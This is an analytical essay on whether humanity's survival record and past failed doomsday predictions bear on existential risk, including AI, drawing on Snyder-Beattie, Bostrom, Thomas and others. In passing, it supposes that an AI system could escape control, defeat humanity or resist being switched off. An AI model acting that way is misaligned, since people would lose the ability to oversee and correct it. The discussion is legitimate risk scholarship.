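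If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans lived about 195,000 years ago, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rounded to 200,000. They concluded that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, since at that rate humanity would have had only a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. They considered it almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, which would have made the chance one in a million. Counting from an earlier starting point gives lower limits on the risk.

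| Start of the record | Length in years | Risk that makes survival a 1-in-10 chance | Risk that makes it a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

The last row counts the survival of earlier human species, such as *Homo erectus*, as part of the same record. This is debatable, since several of those species died out.

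Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the limits against other evidence. The highest extinction rate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about a 1 in 560,000 annual chance for any one species. That is well within the limits from the Ethiopian fossils but slightly above the strictest limit in the table. They also considered *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least 5 kilometres across, which hit the earth about once in 6 million years.

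Supervolcanoes are a difficult case because one recent estimate is that very large eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but most of these would probably not kill everyone. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also modelled survivorship bias and judged it unlikely to change their limits much.

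This result is a success for the event version. Even the cautious limit of 1 in 87,000 a year amounts to little more than 0.1 percent a century, so 200,000 years of human survival are evidence against predictions that an asteroid or a volcano will soon wipe out humanity. The result also doesn't require a uniform prior.

The limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or become smaller over that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, so the earlier years did not test whether humanity could survive them. Applied to those 81 years, the same method gives a limit of 2.8 percent a year, or 1 in 36, because a risk that high would still have left a 10 percent chance of surviving them. That is about 2,400 times the equivalent limit for natural dangers. It is almost useless, since it rules out only risks that would make extinction within a century more than about 94 percent likely.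 The limit would be even higher for the most capable AI systems, which are only a few years old.

The long record still helps with dangers that are partly natural and partly human-made, because it shows how much modern conditions must have raised the risk for a given estimate to be right. Modern travel, for example, could spread a new disease to groups that distance once protected. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest limit.

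Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit the evidence is thin. They cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even his lower figure implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the natural limit of 1 in 14,000. But Kennedy was guessing, the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. The calculation shows that a human-made risk could easily exceed the natural limit, but not that any does.

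## Whether past cases resemble the present one

Counting humanity's safe years from the Stone Age instead of from 1945 lowers the estimated risk for the next century by a factor of more than 1,600. This illustrates the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many reference classes, often with different base rates, and nothing in the case itself settles which one to use.

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so both statistics apply to him, but they support opposite advice. His doctor would do best to use figures for English people with tuberculosis, if those exist. But Smith also has an age, an occupation and a family history, and if the doctor keeps narrowing the class to match him, it will soon contain only Smith.

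Philosophers used to see this as a difficulty for theories that define probability as how often something happens. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that other theories face it too, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thinks part of the problem disappears if we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. Smith can have one chance of benefiting as an Englishman and another as a patient without contradiction. But Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because Smith's doctor still has to decide which probability to act on.

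The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions, according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*. A bank that forecasts whether each of a million borrowers will repay can check its forecasts against the results in many overlapping groups of borrowers and correct them. Statistical methods can't check and correct a forecast about a single case in this way, such as whether AI will destroy humanity.

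### Sorting the warnings

Writers on AI disagree about which other warnings resemble those about AI, even when they agree about the history. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay, groups warnings about AI with Christian prophecies of the end, which its author considers untrustworthy, but excludes warnings about climate change. The Spectator Australia's columnist treats climate change and AI as the same kind of scare. Will Petillo, in his contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, also groups the two, but as warnings that experts support.

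A commenter on the same post suggested ambitious machines as the reference class. Engineers have always built machines that broke down at full power, and promoters have always promised that the next one would be different. An AI that escaped and defeated humanity would have to work superbly in its first serious trial. This class serves a sceptic better than failed prophecies do, because it bears on whether the feared event could happen. However, many machines that failed as prototypes, including aeroplanes, worked well some years later.

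Four properties are useful for sorting warnings. The source matters because evidence is a better guide than revelation, and expert support matters because experts can check the evidence. Severity matters because small disasters are more common than large ones. The fourth property is whether the warning proposes a mechanism, because people can test parts of a mechanism before the disaster comes.

| Warning | Source | Relevant experts | Claimed severity | Mechanism |
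|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Camping's date in 2011 | Revelation | Almost no support | End of the world | Act of God |
| Large Hadron Collider | Conjecture from physics | Rejected it | Destruction of the earth | Black hole |
| *The Population Bomb* | Population and food data | Divided | Hundreds of millions of deaths | Famine |
| Ozone loss | Laboratory chemistry | Increasingly supported it | Skin cancer, damaged crops | Chlorine from CFCs |
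| Nuclear winter | Climate models | Divided | Famine, perhaps extinction | Soot in the stratosphere |
| AI | Theory and experiments | Divided | Extinction | Loss of control over very capable systems |

The warning about AI has little in common with Camping's prophecy except the claimed severity. It most closely resembles the warning about nuclear winter, which also has a detailed mechanism, partial evidence and experts on both sides. This resemblance doesn't help sceptics or believers much, because nobody knows whether the warning about nuclear winter is right.

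### Petillo's list

Petillo claims that warnings with expert support have a respectable record. He accepts three of the four on his list, those about the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war, and rejects the one about overpopulation. He wrote the list from memory but says he did not deliberately choose favourable cases. He hardly considers overpopulation a doomsday prediction, but included it to avoid favouring his own side.

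Expert support is a sensible way to divide the cases, because an observer can assess it before the outcome is known. Physicists dismissed the fear of the Large Hadron Collider, atmospheric chemists came to accept the danger to the ozone layer, and both groups were right. But Petillo judged expert support after the outcomes were known. Memory is unreliable here, because people remember correct warnings as science and forget how many scientists endorsed mistaken ones.

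His list omits at least one large failure. Early in the twentieth century, many prominent biologists and psychologists warned that national intelligence would decline because less able people were having more children, but scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the century. The American officials who expected a swine flu epidemic in 1976, which never came, also had expert support. The global cooling scare of the 1970s, which sceptics often cite, was not an expert failure, because few climate papers of that decade predicted cooling.

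He is also generous in thinking that people have "probably mostly averted" the danger of climate change by investing in cleaner energy. The planet is still warming, and most climate scientists never expected extinction.

Even if the list were complete, it would apply to AI only if a large fraction of the relevant experts accepted the warning. *Memetic Judo #1* names three eminent researchers who are worried, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but they don't show what most of the field thinks, and sceptics can cite Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in reply. It is also unclear who the relevant experts are, since people who build AI systems know how the present ones work but have no experience of systems far more capable than themselves. The list is a good reason to reject a base rate of zero for expert-backed warnings, but it can't provide a reliable alternative figure.

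### The messiah comparison

Briggs compared warnings about AI to prophecies of a messiah, and he also compared effective altruists to members of a religion. Many effective altruists pledge part of their income, as churchgoers tithe. Many follow special diets, and they meet to discuss ethics and study texts by a recognised elite. Briggs was not surprised that some members of such a community wanted to prepare for a messiah.

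One reader objected that Christians claim to know what their god wants, whereas people who fear AI expect its goals to be unknown or bizarre. In that respect, warnings about AI are closer to tales of a sorcerer who summons a demon. The same reader doubted that messianic prophecy is as common as Briggs implied. Christianity is by far the largest example, and it has influenced many later saviour stories. If so, Briggs's class contains fewer independent failures than it seems to.

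The reader then proposed a different class, societies that encountered a much stronger power. In 1519 a few hundred Spaniards landed in Mexico, and within about two years the Aztec capital had fallen. Historians doubt the story that the Aztecs took Hernán Cortés for a god, and smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies were responsible for much of the defeat. But many other peoples fared similarly against Europeans.

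These conquests don't improve the record of prophets, since they are events rather than successful predictions, but they show that the base rate depends on how someone describes AI. No god-like creature has ever arrived, but newcomers with better technology have overwhelmed many societies. Briggs's description fits the hope that AI will bring a paradise, while the fear that people will lose control to something more capable is closer to conquest.

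Even a well-founded warning can also resemble religious prophecy. An article from the Social Science Research Council lists stages that religious and technological stories of apocalypse share, including a prophecy that calls on listeners to prepare, a time of tribulation, and a climax at which humanity's survival is at stake. It gives an approaching asteroid as one example of the climax. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the earth, their warning would fit most of this pattern. They would be a small group with special knowledge, urging everyone to prepare for a disaster that only preparation could prevent.

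In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Briggs praised the reply that the risk from AI is real but so strange that nobody knows how to explain it, so people fall back on the Christian story they already know. If people would tell the story this way whether or not AI is dangerous, its resemblance to the Christian one is not evidence either way.

His comparison is more damaging to arguments from popularity. A belief that resembles a successful religion may spread because it gives people a purpose and a community. The number of people who hold it is then weaker evidence that it is true, and so is agreement among the group's leading figures. This does not weaken technical arguments about AI.

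### Calling one's own case different

Defenders of the track-record argument can answer all these distinctions by saying that every generation calls its own case different. *On AI Doom* grants that if every generation had expected Armageddon and had good arguments for it, it would be rational to disregard even a reasonable-sounding fear today. It quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who was writing in 1830 about decline rather than extinction. He remarked that earlier generations had also said society was past its best days, with as much apparent reason.

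The essay finds that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began with nuclear weapons. Ben Landau-Taylor's history in Palladium likewise finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. "Every generation" therefore means the last three or four, unless the sceptic includes religious believers. One reason to include them is that William Miller's followers found his arithmetic as convincing as many people now find the arguments about AI.

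Another commenter on Briggs's post argued that people who have heard many convincing arguments for false conclusions are right to give little weight to how convincing a new one sounds. But anyone who took this to the extreme could never learn from an argument. He proposed relying on methods that produce true beliefs more often than average, such as inviting criticism and thinking for a long time, and he believed that the people working on AI risk had such methods. Miller's followers probably thought well of their methods too, so an outsider needs an independent check, such as how well the group has predicted other things.

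Narrowing a reference class is principled when the excluded cases differ from the rest in something that affects the outcome. An insurer has good reason to separate smokers from non-smokers, because smoking kills people. Someone estimating the risk of nuclear war has good reason to leave out the years before nuclear weapons existed. The criterion must also apply to inconvenient cases. Someone who drops the religious prophecies because they lacked expert support has to keep the failed warning about declining intelligence, which experts supported.

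Miller's movement is an example of special pleading. When March 1844 passed, some of his followers recalculated with the calendar of the Karaites, a Jewish sect, and arrived at 22 October. They changed the date but still assumed that the Book of Daniel contained one. The change gave nobody a reason to think the new prediction was more reliable than the old one.

A defender of the warning about AI who sets aside earlier predictions because they were not about AI has to name a relevant difference, for example that no earlier technology could make plans of its own or resist being switched off. If that is right, the earlier technologies are poor comparisons. But no past technology has been far more capable than people, so a comparison limited to such technologies has no base rate, and the defender still needs separate evidence that the danger is large.

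Sceptics can also be guilty of special pleading. Some count the thinning of the ozone layer as a false alarm because the worst never happened, though they would not conclude that measles is harmless because a vaccinated child stays healthy.

### Whether the process has changed

Even a well-chosen reference class is a poor guide if the process that produced its record has changed. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew for decades, to about 26 million around 1915, then fell to about 3 million by 1960. *Memetic Judo #1* uses this fall to show that predictions that things will continue as before often fail, and argues that they are even less reliable now, when technology changes the world so quickly that people's grandparents would barely recognise it.

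The example of horses shows that a trend can reverse, but it doesn't help anyone predict which trend will. A farmer in 1915 could have learned more about the future of horses from the tractors already on sale than from a general rule that trends end. Rapid change also doesn't discredit the record of failed predictions on its own, because Wells, Ehrlich and most of the other failed prophets on the secular lists made their predictions in the twentieth century, when the world was already changing quickly.

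Connor Leahy's blast radius argument is more specific because it is based on the trend that matters, the growing destructive power of technology. *Memetic Judo #1* adds that powerful AI could destroy everything by accident.

History supports the part about accidents. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons were about 600 times the size of the Hiroshima explosion, and the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers, who were among the best physicists in the world, had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly contribute to the explosion.

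The literal blast radius, however, stopped growing long ago. The largest bomb ever exploded was a Soviet one of about 50 megatons, in 1961. Later weapons were mostly smaller, because more accurate missiles did not need such large warheads. Leahy can reply that the greatest possible damage has not fallen, since people still know how to build large bombs. But a trend in destructive power can end when nobody has a use for more of it. Like the track-record argument, his extrapolation is an induction from past technologies, and it too needs a reason to think that AI belongs with swords and bombs. An engineered virus or an AI system would do its damage by spreading or by making decisions, so the size of past explosions is little evidence of the harm either could do.

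In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gives a reason why a long run of harmless inventions might end without any trend leading up to it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black one is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and he attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

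A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it. Governments could not have banned glass, metal and batteries and kept a modern economy. Some extortionist or nihilist would have destroyed a city, and others would have done the same. Before physicists studied the question, nobody could be sure that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

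Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gains much stronger policing and global government. By devastation he means an event that kills at least 15 percent of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. That is well short of extinction, although he also describes an existential version. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

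The urn is a good answer to the claim that humanity will survive the next invention because it has survived all the others, but it doesn't make the past irrelevant. If people draw at random from a well-mixed urn, a long run without a black ball is some evidence that black balls are rare, which Bostrom's appeal to luck leaves out. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to the urn and gets a risk for the next century of between 1 and 90 percent, depending on whether each draw is a year, a year of one person's life or a sum of economic output. It also suggests that black balls may lie deeper in the urn, in which case early draws would reveal little about later ones. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, argues that statistics can't settle whether the urn holds a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty.

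Inventors also have some idea of what they are trying to make, and each invention can change how dangerous the others are. Better medicine, for example, makes an engineered disease less likely to kill everyone. Finding out whether AI is a black ball therefore requires studying AI and the available defences, because the colours of the earlier balls are not enough to determine it.

### Whether the present is special

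Arguments that the process has changed imply that the present is unusual. Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), argues that people should be extremely sceptical of that. Copernicus showed that the earth is not at the centre of the universe, and deBoer wants commentators to assume that their own time is not central either. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform the world, will live for 100. He puts the chance that Harari's lifetime overlaps with the most important period in history at 0.33 percent, though 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033 percent. He adds that people naturally exaggerate the importance of their own time. He accepts that a time could be special, but thinks that believing so requires extraordinary evidence.

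One of his readers compared this to using the usual accident rate to judge the safety of a flight that has already lost a wing. The reader thought nuclear weapons alone made the period since 1945 unlike the rest of history.

Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), answered that the right calculation depends on the kind of event. DeBoer's method suits asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century. The birth of the greatest playwright is more likely when more people are alive, and about 7 percent of all people who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions and the dangers they bring depend on technological progress, much of which is recent. Alexander also pointed out that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in the Petrov incident of 1983 or the Cuban missile crisis, both within living memory, which would be an astonishing coincidence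 by deBoer's method.

To estimate how much progress falls within one lifetime, Alexander noted that world output had tripled since deBoer's birth, from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion. He preferred to measure relative growth, so that a doubling counts the same whenever it happens. On that measure, deBoer's lifetime contains about 20 percent of all economic growth. The share is 20 percent only if the count starts when output was about half a trillion dollars a year, roughly the level of the sixteenth century, because output has tripled five times since then. Starting with the first farmers, when output was perhaps $4 billion a year, would reduce the share to about 11 percent, which is still more than 300 times deBoer's corrected figure.

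After also looking at productivity, Alexander estimated a 15 percent chance that the most important advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime. The invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution are the only two changes of their size so far, so he put the chance of another in a lifetime at about 30 percent. His figure for an apocalypse, perhaps 7 percent, is much less reliable. It is the share of all people so far who would be alive if the world ended tomorrow, and he admitted that this is not the chance that the world will end, which he did not know how to calculate.

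His best reply is that none of these figures should matter much, because prior probabilities are "easy-come, easy-go". A baby has about a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. DeBoer's principle can set a starting point but can't replace evidence about what AI systems do.

DeBoer replied that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times extraordinary. I agree that they did, and DeBoer's own evidence suggests that they were right. In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* he imagines an American who travels from 1910 to 1960 and finds electricity, refrigerators and cars almost everywhere. By then the share of babies who died in their first year had fallen from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent. Someone in 1910 who expected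 daily life to change completely would have been correct. If several recent lifetimes have been extraordinary, another one would be less surprising.

DeBoer's stronger point is that progress has slowed. A time traveller from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of the same appliances, and the economist Robert Gordon has documented the slowdown after 1970 in detail. This is good evidence against extrapolating human progress along a smooth exponential curve. It is weaker evidence about AI, because living standards are an average, and one technology can advance quickly while most others stand still. DeBoer's 2024 description of AI as a tool for mediocre student essays and fantasy football logos is also out of date, because AI systems have become far more capable since then.

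### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about an induction of the same form, called the pessimistic induction. It holds that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so present theories are probably false too. Larry Laudan gave the best-known version in 1981, with a list of theories that had once worked well, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light travels through an invisible ether. Scientists had good evidence for both and later abandoned them. Laudan used the induction to argue against scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is a good reason to think it at least roughly true.

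Several replies to Laudan concern his sample of theories, which he picked himself. Moti Mizrahi objected in 2013 that an induction needs a random sample. When Mizrahi drew one from reference works, most of the theories in it were still accepted, although reference works may favour theories that have survived. Marc Lange pointed out in 2002 that a few fields that frequently replace their theories can fill a list with failures even while most theories remain accepted. Sceptics' lists of failed predictions have the same fault when they include several dates from one prophet.

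Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that Laudan's sample is also too old. Scientific work has grown so fast that most of it dates from after 1950, while Laudan's examples come mostly from earlier centuries. A similar reply about predictions of doom is that people made most of them before anyone could test their mechanisms. In both debates, though, recent theories and warnings may look better than old ones partly because there has been less time to find their flaws.

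Peter Lewis made a different objection in 2001, about base rates. Success can be a reliable sign of truth even if most successful theories are false, as long as false theories greatly outnumber true ones to begin with. The same can be true of expert support. Suppose 10 out of 1,010 warnings concern real dangers, and experts endorse 9 of those 10 and 50 of the 1,000 mistaken ones. Of the 59 warnings they endorse, 50 are mistaken, so a sceptic could compile a long list of expert failures. Yet their endorsement raises the chance that a warning is right from about 1 percent to 15 percent. To show that expert support is worthless, a sceptic would also have to count the mistaken warnings that experts rejected, which lists of failed predictions leave out.

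## Whether survival hides the evidence of danger

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to write it down, so even a complete list of past warnings would include no correct prediction of extinction. People who worry about existential risk often answer the track-record argument this way, and conclude that the clean record proves nothing.

The premise of this reply is correct. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them, and extinction is the clearest example. *Observer selection effects*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, describes a milder case from daily life, in which a driver uses two traffic queues, one moving at half the speed of the other. She spends two thirds of her time in the slow one, so most of what she sees is slow traffic.

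The conclusion is more doubtful. A man who wakes up after a heart operation could not have observed his own death, but he still has some reason to think his surgeon is good, because good surgeons' patients wake up more often.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made the best-known case that survivors underestimate danger. Their simplest model covers one stretch of the past, such as a million years, and one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcano eruption. The catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q.

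In their example P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets like the earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them and kills everyone on 450. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of these have an eruption in their past. The survivors' histories therefore contain an eruption in one case out of 11, although the true rate is one in two. The true rate is higher by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ)/Q = (1 − 0.5 + 0.05)/0.1 = 5.5.

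Ćirković and colleagues call this factor the overconfidence parameter. It grows quickly as the catastrophe becomes deadlier.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Overconfidence factor when P = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 50.5 |
| 0% | No limit |

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded that, for events that would certainly kill everyone, people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They named the range of disasters that survivors can't find in their past the "anthropic shadow". Ćirković (2007) had already explained in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that although people can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow, they can't expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because they would not be here to look.

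Ćirković and colleagues thought the bias affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, solar flares and exploding stars, to the extent that scientists rely on the earth's own history. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the bias; astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, for example. Ćirković and colleagues also objected to CERN's cosmic-ray argument for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They thought the earth's survival is not reassuring, since nobody could have observed anything else.

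Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered disasters that would sterilise a whole region of space, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. They argued that the survival of life on earth for almost 4 billion years does not seem to rule out such disasters typically striking a region like ours every 10,000 years, because the earth may simply have been lucky. If disasters were that frequent, "future prospects would be bleak".

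Tegmark and Bostrom then found a way to put an upper limit on the danger without relying on the earth's survival. The earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If sterilising disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before a disaster had time to strike. They used the earth's late formation to calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. The limit doesn't apply to disasters that people cause with new technology.

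### A volcano and a barking dog

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks no correction was needed. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) begins with a case called Supervolcano. Before each generation of people, a volcano has a chance P of erupting, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, studies the rocks and works out how often the volcano has erupted. Thomas argues that if the record is long, Jack should conclude that P is close to the frequency he finds.

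His reason comes from a second case, Barking Dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog Gemma sometimes barks when she sees heads, and Jacob knows how likely she is to bark. This time she never does. If Jacob had not been watching, her silence would suggest that there were few heads, but he has counted them. If 40 tosses out of 100 were heads, his best estimate is that the coin lands heads about 40 percent of the time, and Gemma's silence does not change that estimate.

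An eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption to a bark. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal.

One objection is that Jacob would have been there to hear a bark, while Jack would not exist if an earlier eruption had been fatal. Thomas therefore introduces Jill, who knows everything Jack knows about the earth but lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have discovered that life on earth had ended, so the shadow does not affect her, and she can estimate the risk from the record without correcting for it. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same estimate because he has the same evidence. Jack could not easily have had different evidence, but that doesn't change what his evidence supports.

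The calculation behind the factor of 5.5 is correct but incomplete. Suppose Jack knows that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption, and that exactly one eruption has occurred in 11 periods. He wants to compare the hypothesis that the volcano erupts in half of all periods with the hypothesis that it erupts in one period out of 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
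|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Lower, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | Higher, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Lower, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among worlds that survive, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is more typical of the higher rate. But hardly any worlds with the higher rate survive that long, and this matters far more. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, so the two effects of survival cancel out exactly. Thomas calls looking only at the middle row a form of base-rate neglect, because it ignores how rare such survivors would be.

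Thomas finds the same mistake in Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation, which assumes that observers exist and counts only the earth's late formation as evidence. When he includes all the evidence, he finds that sterilising disasters happen less than once in 4.5 billion years. That is less than twice their figure, so their correction made little difference in practice. He also argues that the limits on natural extinction risk inferred from humanity's long survival need no adjustment for survivorship.

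He thinks the shadow is persuasive because it resembles a familiar case. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, and this tells her almost nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. But if she knows the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but her catch is uninformative only in the first. Jack's existence is like the second net, because a late generation is more likely to exist if eruptions are rare.

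### Being a random survivor

Suppose a galaxy has 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, all with equal populations. After a million years, people survive on 900 of the safe planets and 100 of the dangerous ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should be 90 percent confident that it is safe, because 900 of the 1,000 surviving planets are. Without taking her survival into account, she should be only 50 percent confident. She could never have observed her own extinction, but her survival is still evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of nine.

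This assumes that she is equally likely to be any of the survivors, which is natural when both kinds of planet exist and she doesn't know which is hers. It is more controversial when she is uncertain about the whole universe. Suppose there are only 1,000 planets, and either all of them are safe or all are dangerous. Somebody will survive in both cases, on 900 planets if they are safe or on 100 if they are dangerous, so she has to decide whether her own survival is evidence that the planets are safe.

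*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two standard principles philosophers have for such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses that make their existence more likely, usually those with more observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if they were a random pick from a reference class of observers, and the answer can depend on who belongs to that class.

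If each planet has as many people before the danger as after it, and she began with even odds, the principles give these results.

| Assumption | Confidence that the universe is safe |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 90% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 84% |
| Self-sampling from survivors only | 50% |

Only the last assumption makes survival worthless as evidence. Toby Crisford reached much the same conclusion two years before Thomas, in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He found that the shadow requires a very large number of inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history. He thought the first condition plausible but the second arbitrary. It is unclear, for instance, whether "the same point" would mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms or 100,000 years after its inhabitants learn to speak.

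In place of the barking dog, Crisford imagines a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky should expect their history to contain unusually few catastrophes, but a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, and the two considerations "precisely cancel". He described himself as extremely uncertain. When Thomas's paper appeared, he commented in a forum discussion that its main claim was the one he had been arguing for.

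A defender of the shadow could refuse to treat her own existence as evidence. Crisford tests this with a game of Russian roulette in which a player picks one of two guns without knowing which is which. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. She pulls the trigger and survives. If she learned nothing from surviving, she should be as willing to switch guns for the next round as to keep the one she has. But players who plan to keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to switch have about a one in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. A player who wants to live should therefore treat surviving the first round as evidence that she is holding the safer gun.

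The same reasoning applies to the popular claim that humanity's survival of the Cold War is no evidence about how dangerous it was. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor (2023) supposes that the chance of extinction was either 99 percent or 10 percent, with both equally likely beforehand. Survival is 90 times as probable if the chance was 10 percent. Taylor shows that self-indication and self-sampling both give odds of 90 to 1 in favor of the lower risk, even if the earth is the only inhabited planet.

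Thomas does not choose between the two principles. He holds that people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, without first working out what they would believe if they had no idea who they were, though he expects this view to be controversial. He also assumes that "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" are equally likely whatever the rate of eruptions, so Jack learns nothing about volcanoes from discovering that he is Jack.

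After Rose (2024) posted the paper on the effective altruism forum, Scott Alexander asked whether Thomas was using self-indication without mentioning it. A commenter named Trammell replied with an example in which the yearly risk is equally likely to be one half or one tenth, and the world has survived the first of two possible years. Self-sampling and self-indication both lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 36 percent. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the two principles differ slightly if there are two planets, with self-sampling giving 38.5 percent and self-indication 35.7 percent. Trammell attributed the difference to the separate doomsday argument, and Finnveden doubted that any large anthropic shadow would remain under a reasonable reference class. Alexander concluded that the shadow might still hold for someone willing to accept "weird things about reference classes".

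Brewer and colleagues, who study what the earth's history implies about life elsewhere, argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. That would count against using a class made up only of survivors, since it leaves out the people whose fate is in question. But they support their claim with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory to later work.

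### Turchin's defence

Before Thomas's paper, Alexey Turchin had defended the shadow against the version of the objection that relies on self-indication. In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), he accepts that if safe and dangerous planets are equally common at first, most survivors will be on safe ones, but he argues that dangerous planets may be much more common. He imagines 10,000 planets where life has a 1 percent chance of surviving and 10 where it is certain to survive. At the end, 100 dangerous planets and 10 safe ones are inhabited, so most observers are on dangerous planets where life survived by luck.

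The arithmetic is right, but survival is still evidence of safety in this example, because it cuts the odds that a planet is dangerous by a factor of 100, from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1. A surviving planet is still probably dangerous only because dangerous planets were so common to begin with. Turchin admits that nobody has data on what proportion of real planets are dangerous, though he cites a computer simulation by Toby Tyrrell in which chance played a large part in keeping planets habitable.

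Turchin also proposes a narrow reference class of people who can understand the anthropic shadow. Few such people lived before the late twentieth century, so on this view the survival of hunter-gatherers is no evidence about natural dangers. This is close to the kind of class that Crisford thought the argument needed. Oddly, it makes the evidence about asteroids depend on when philosophers started to discuss selection effects.

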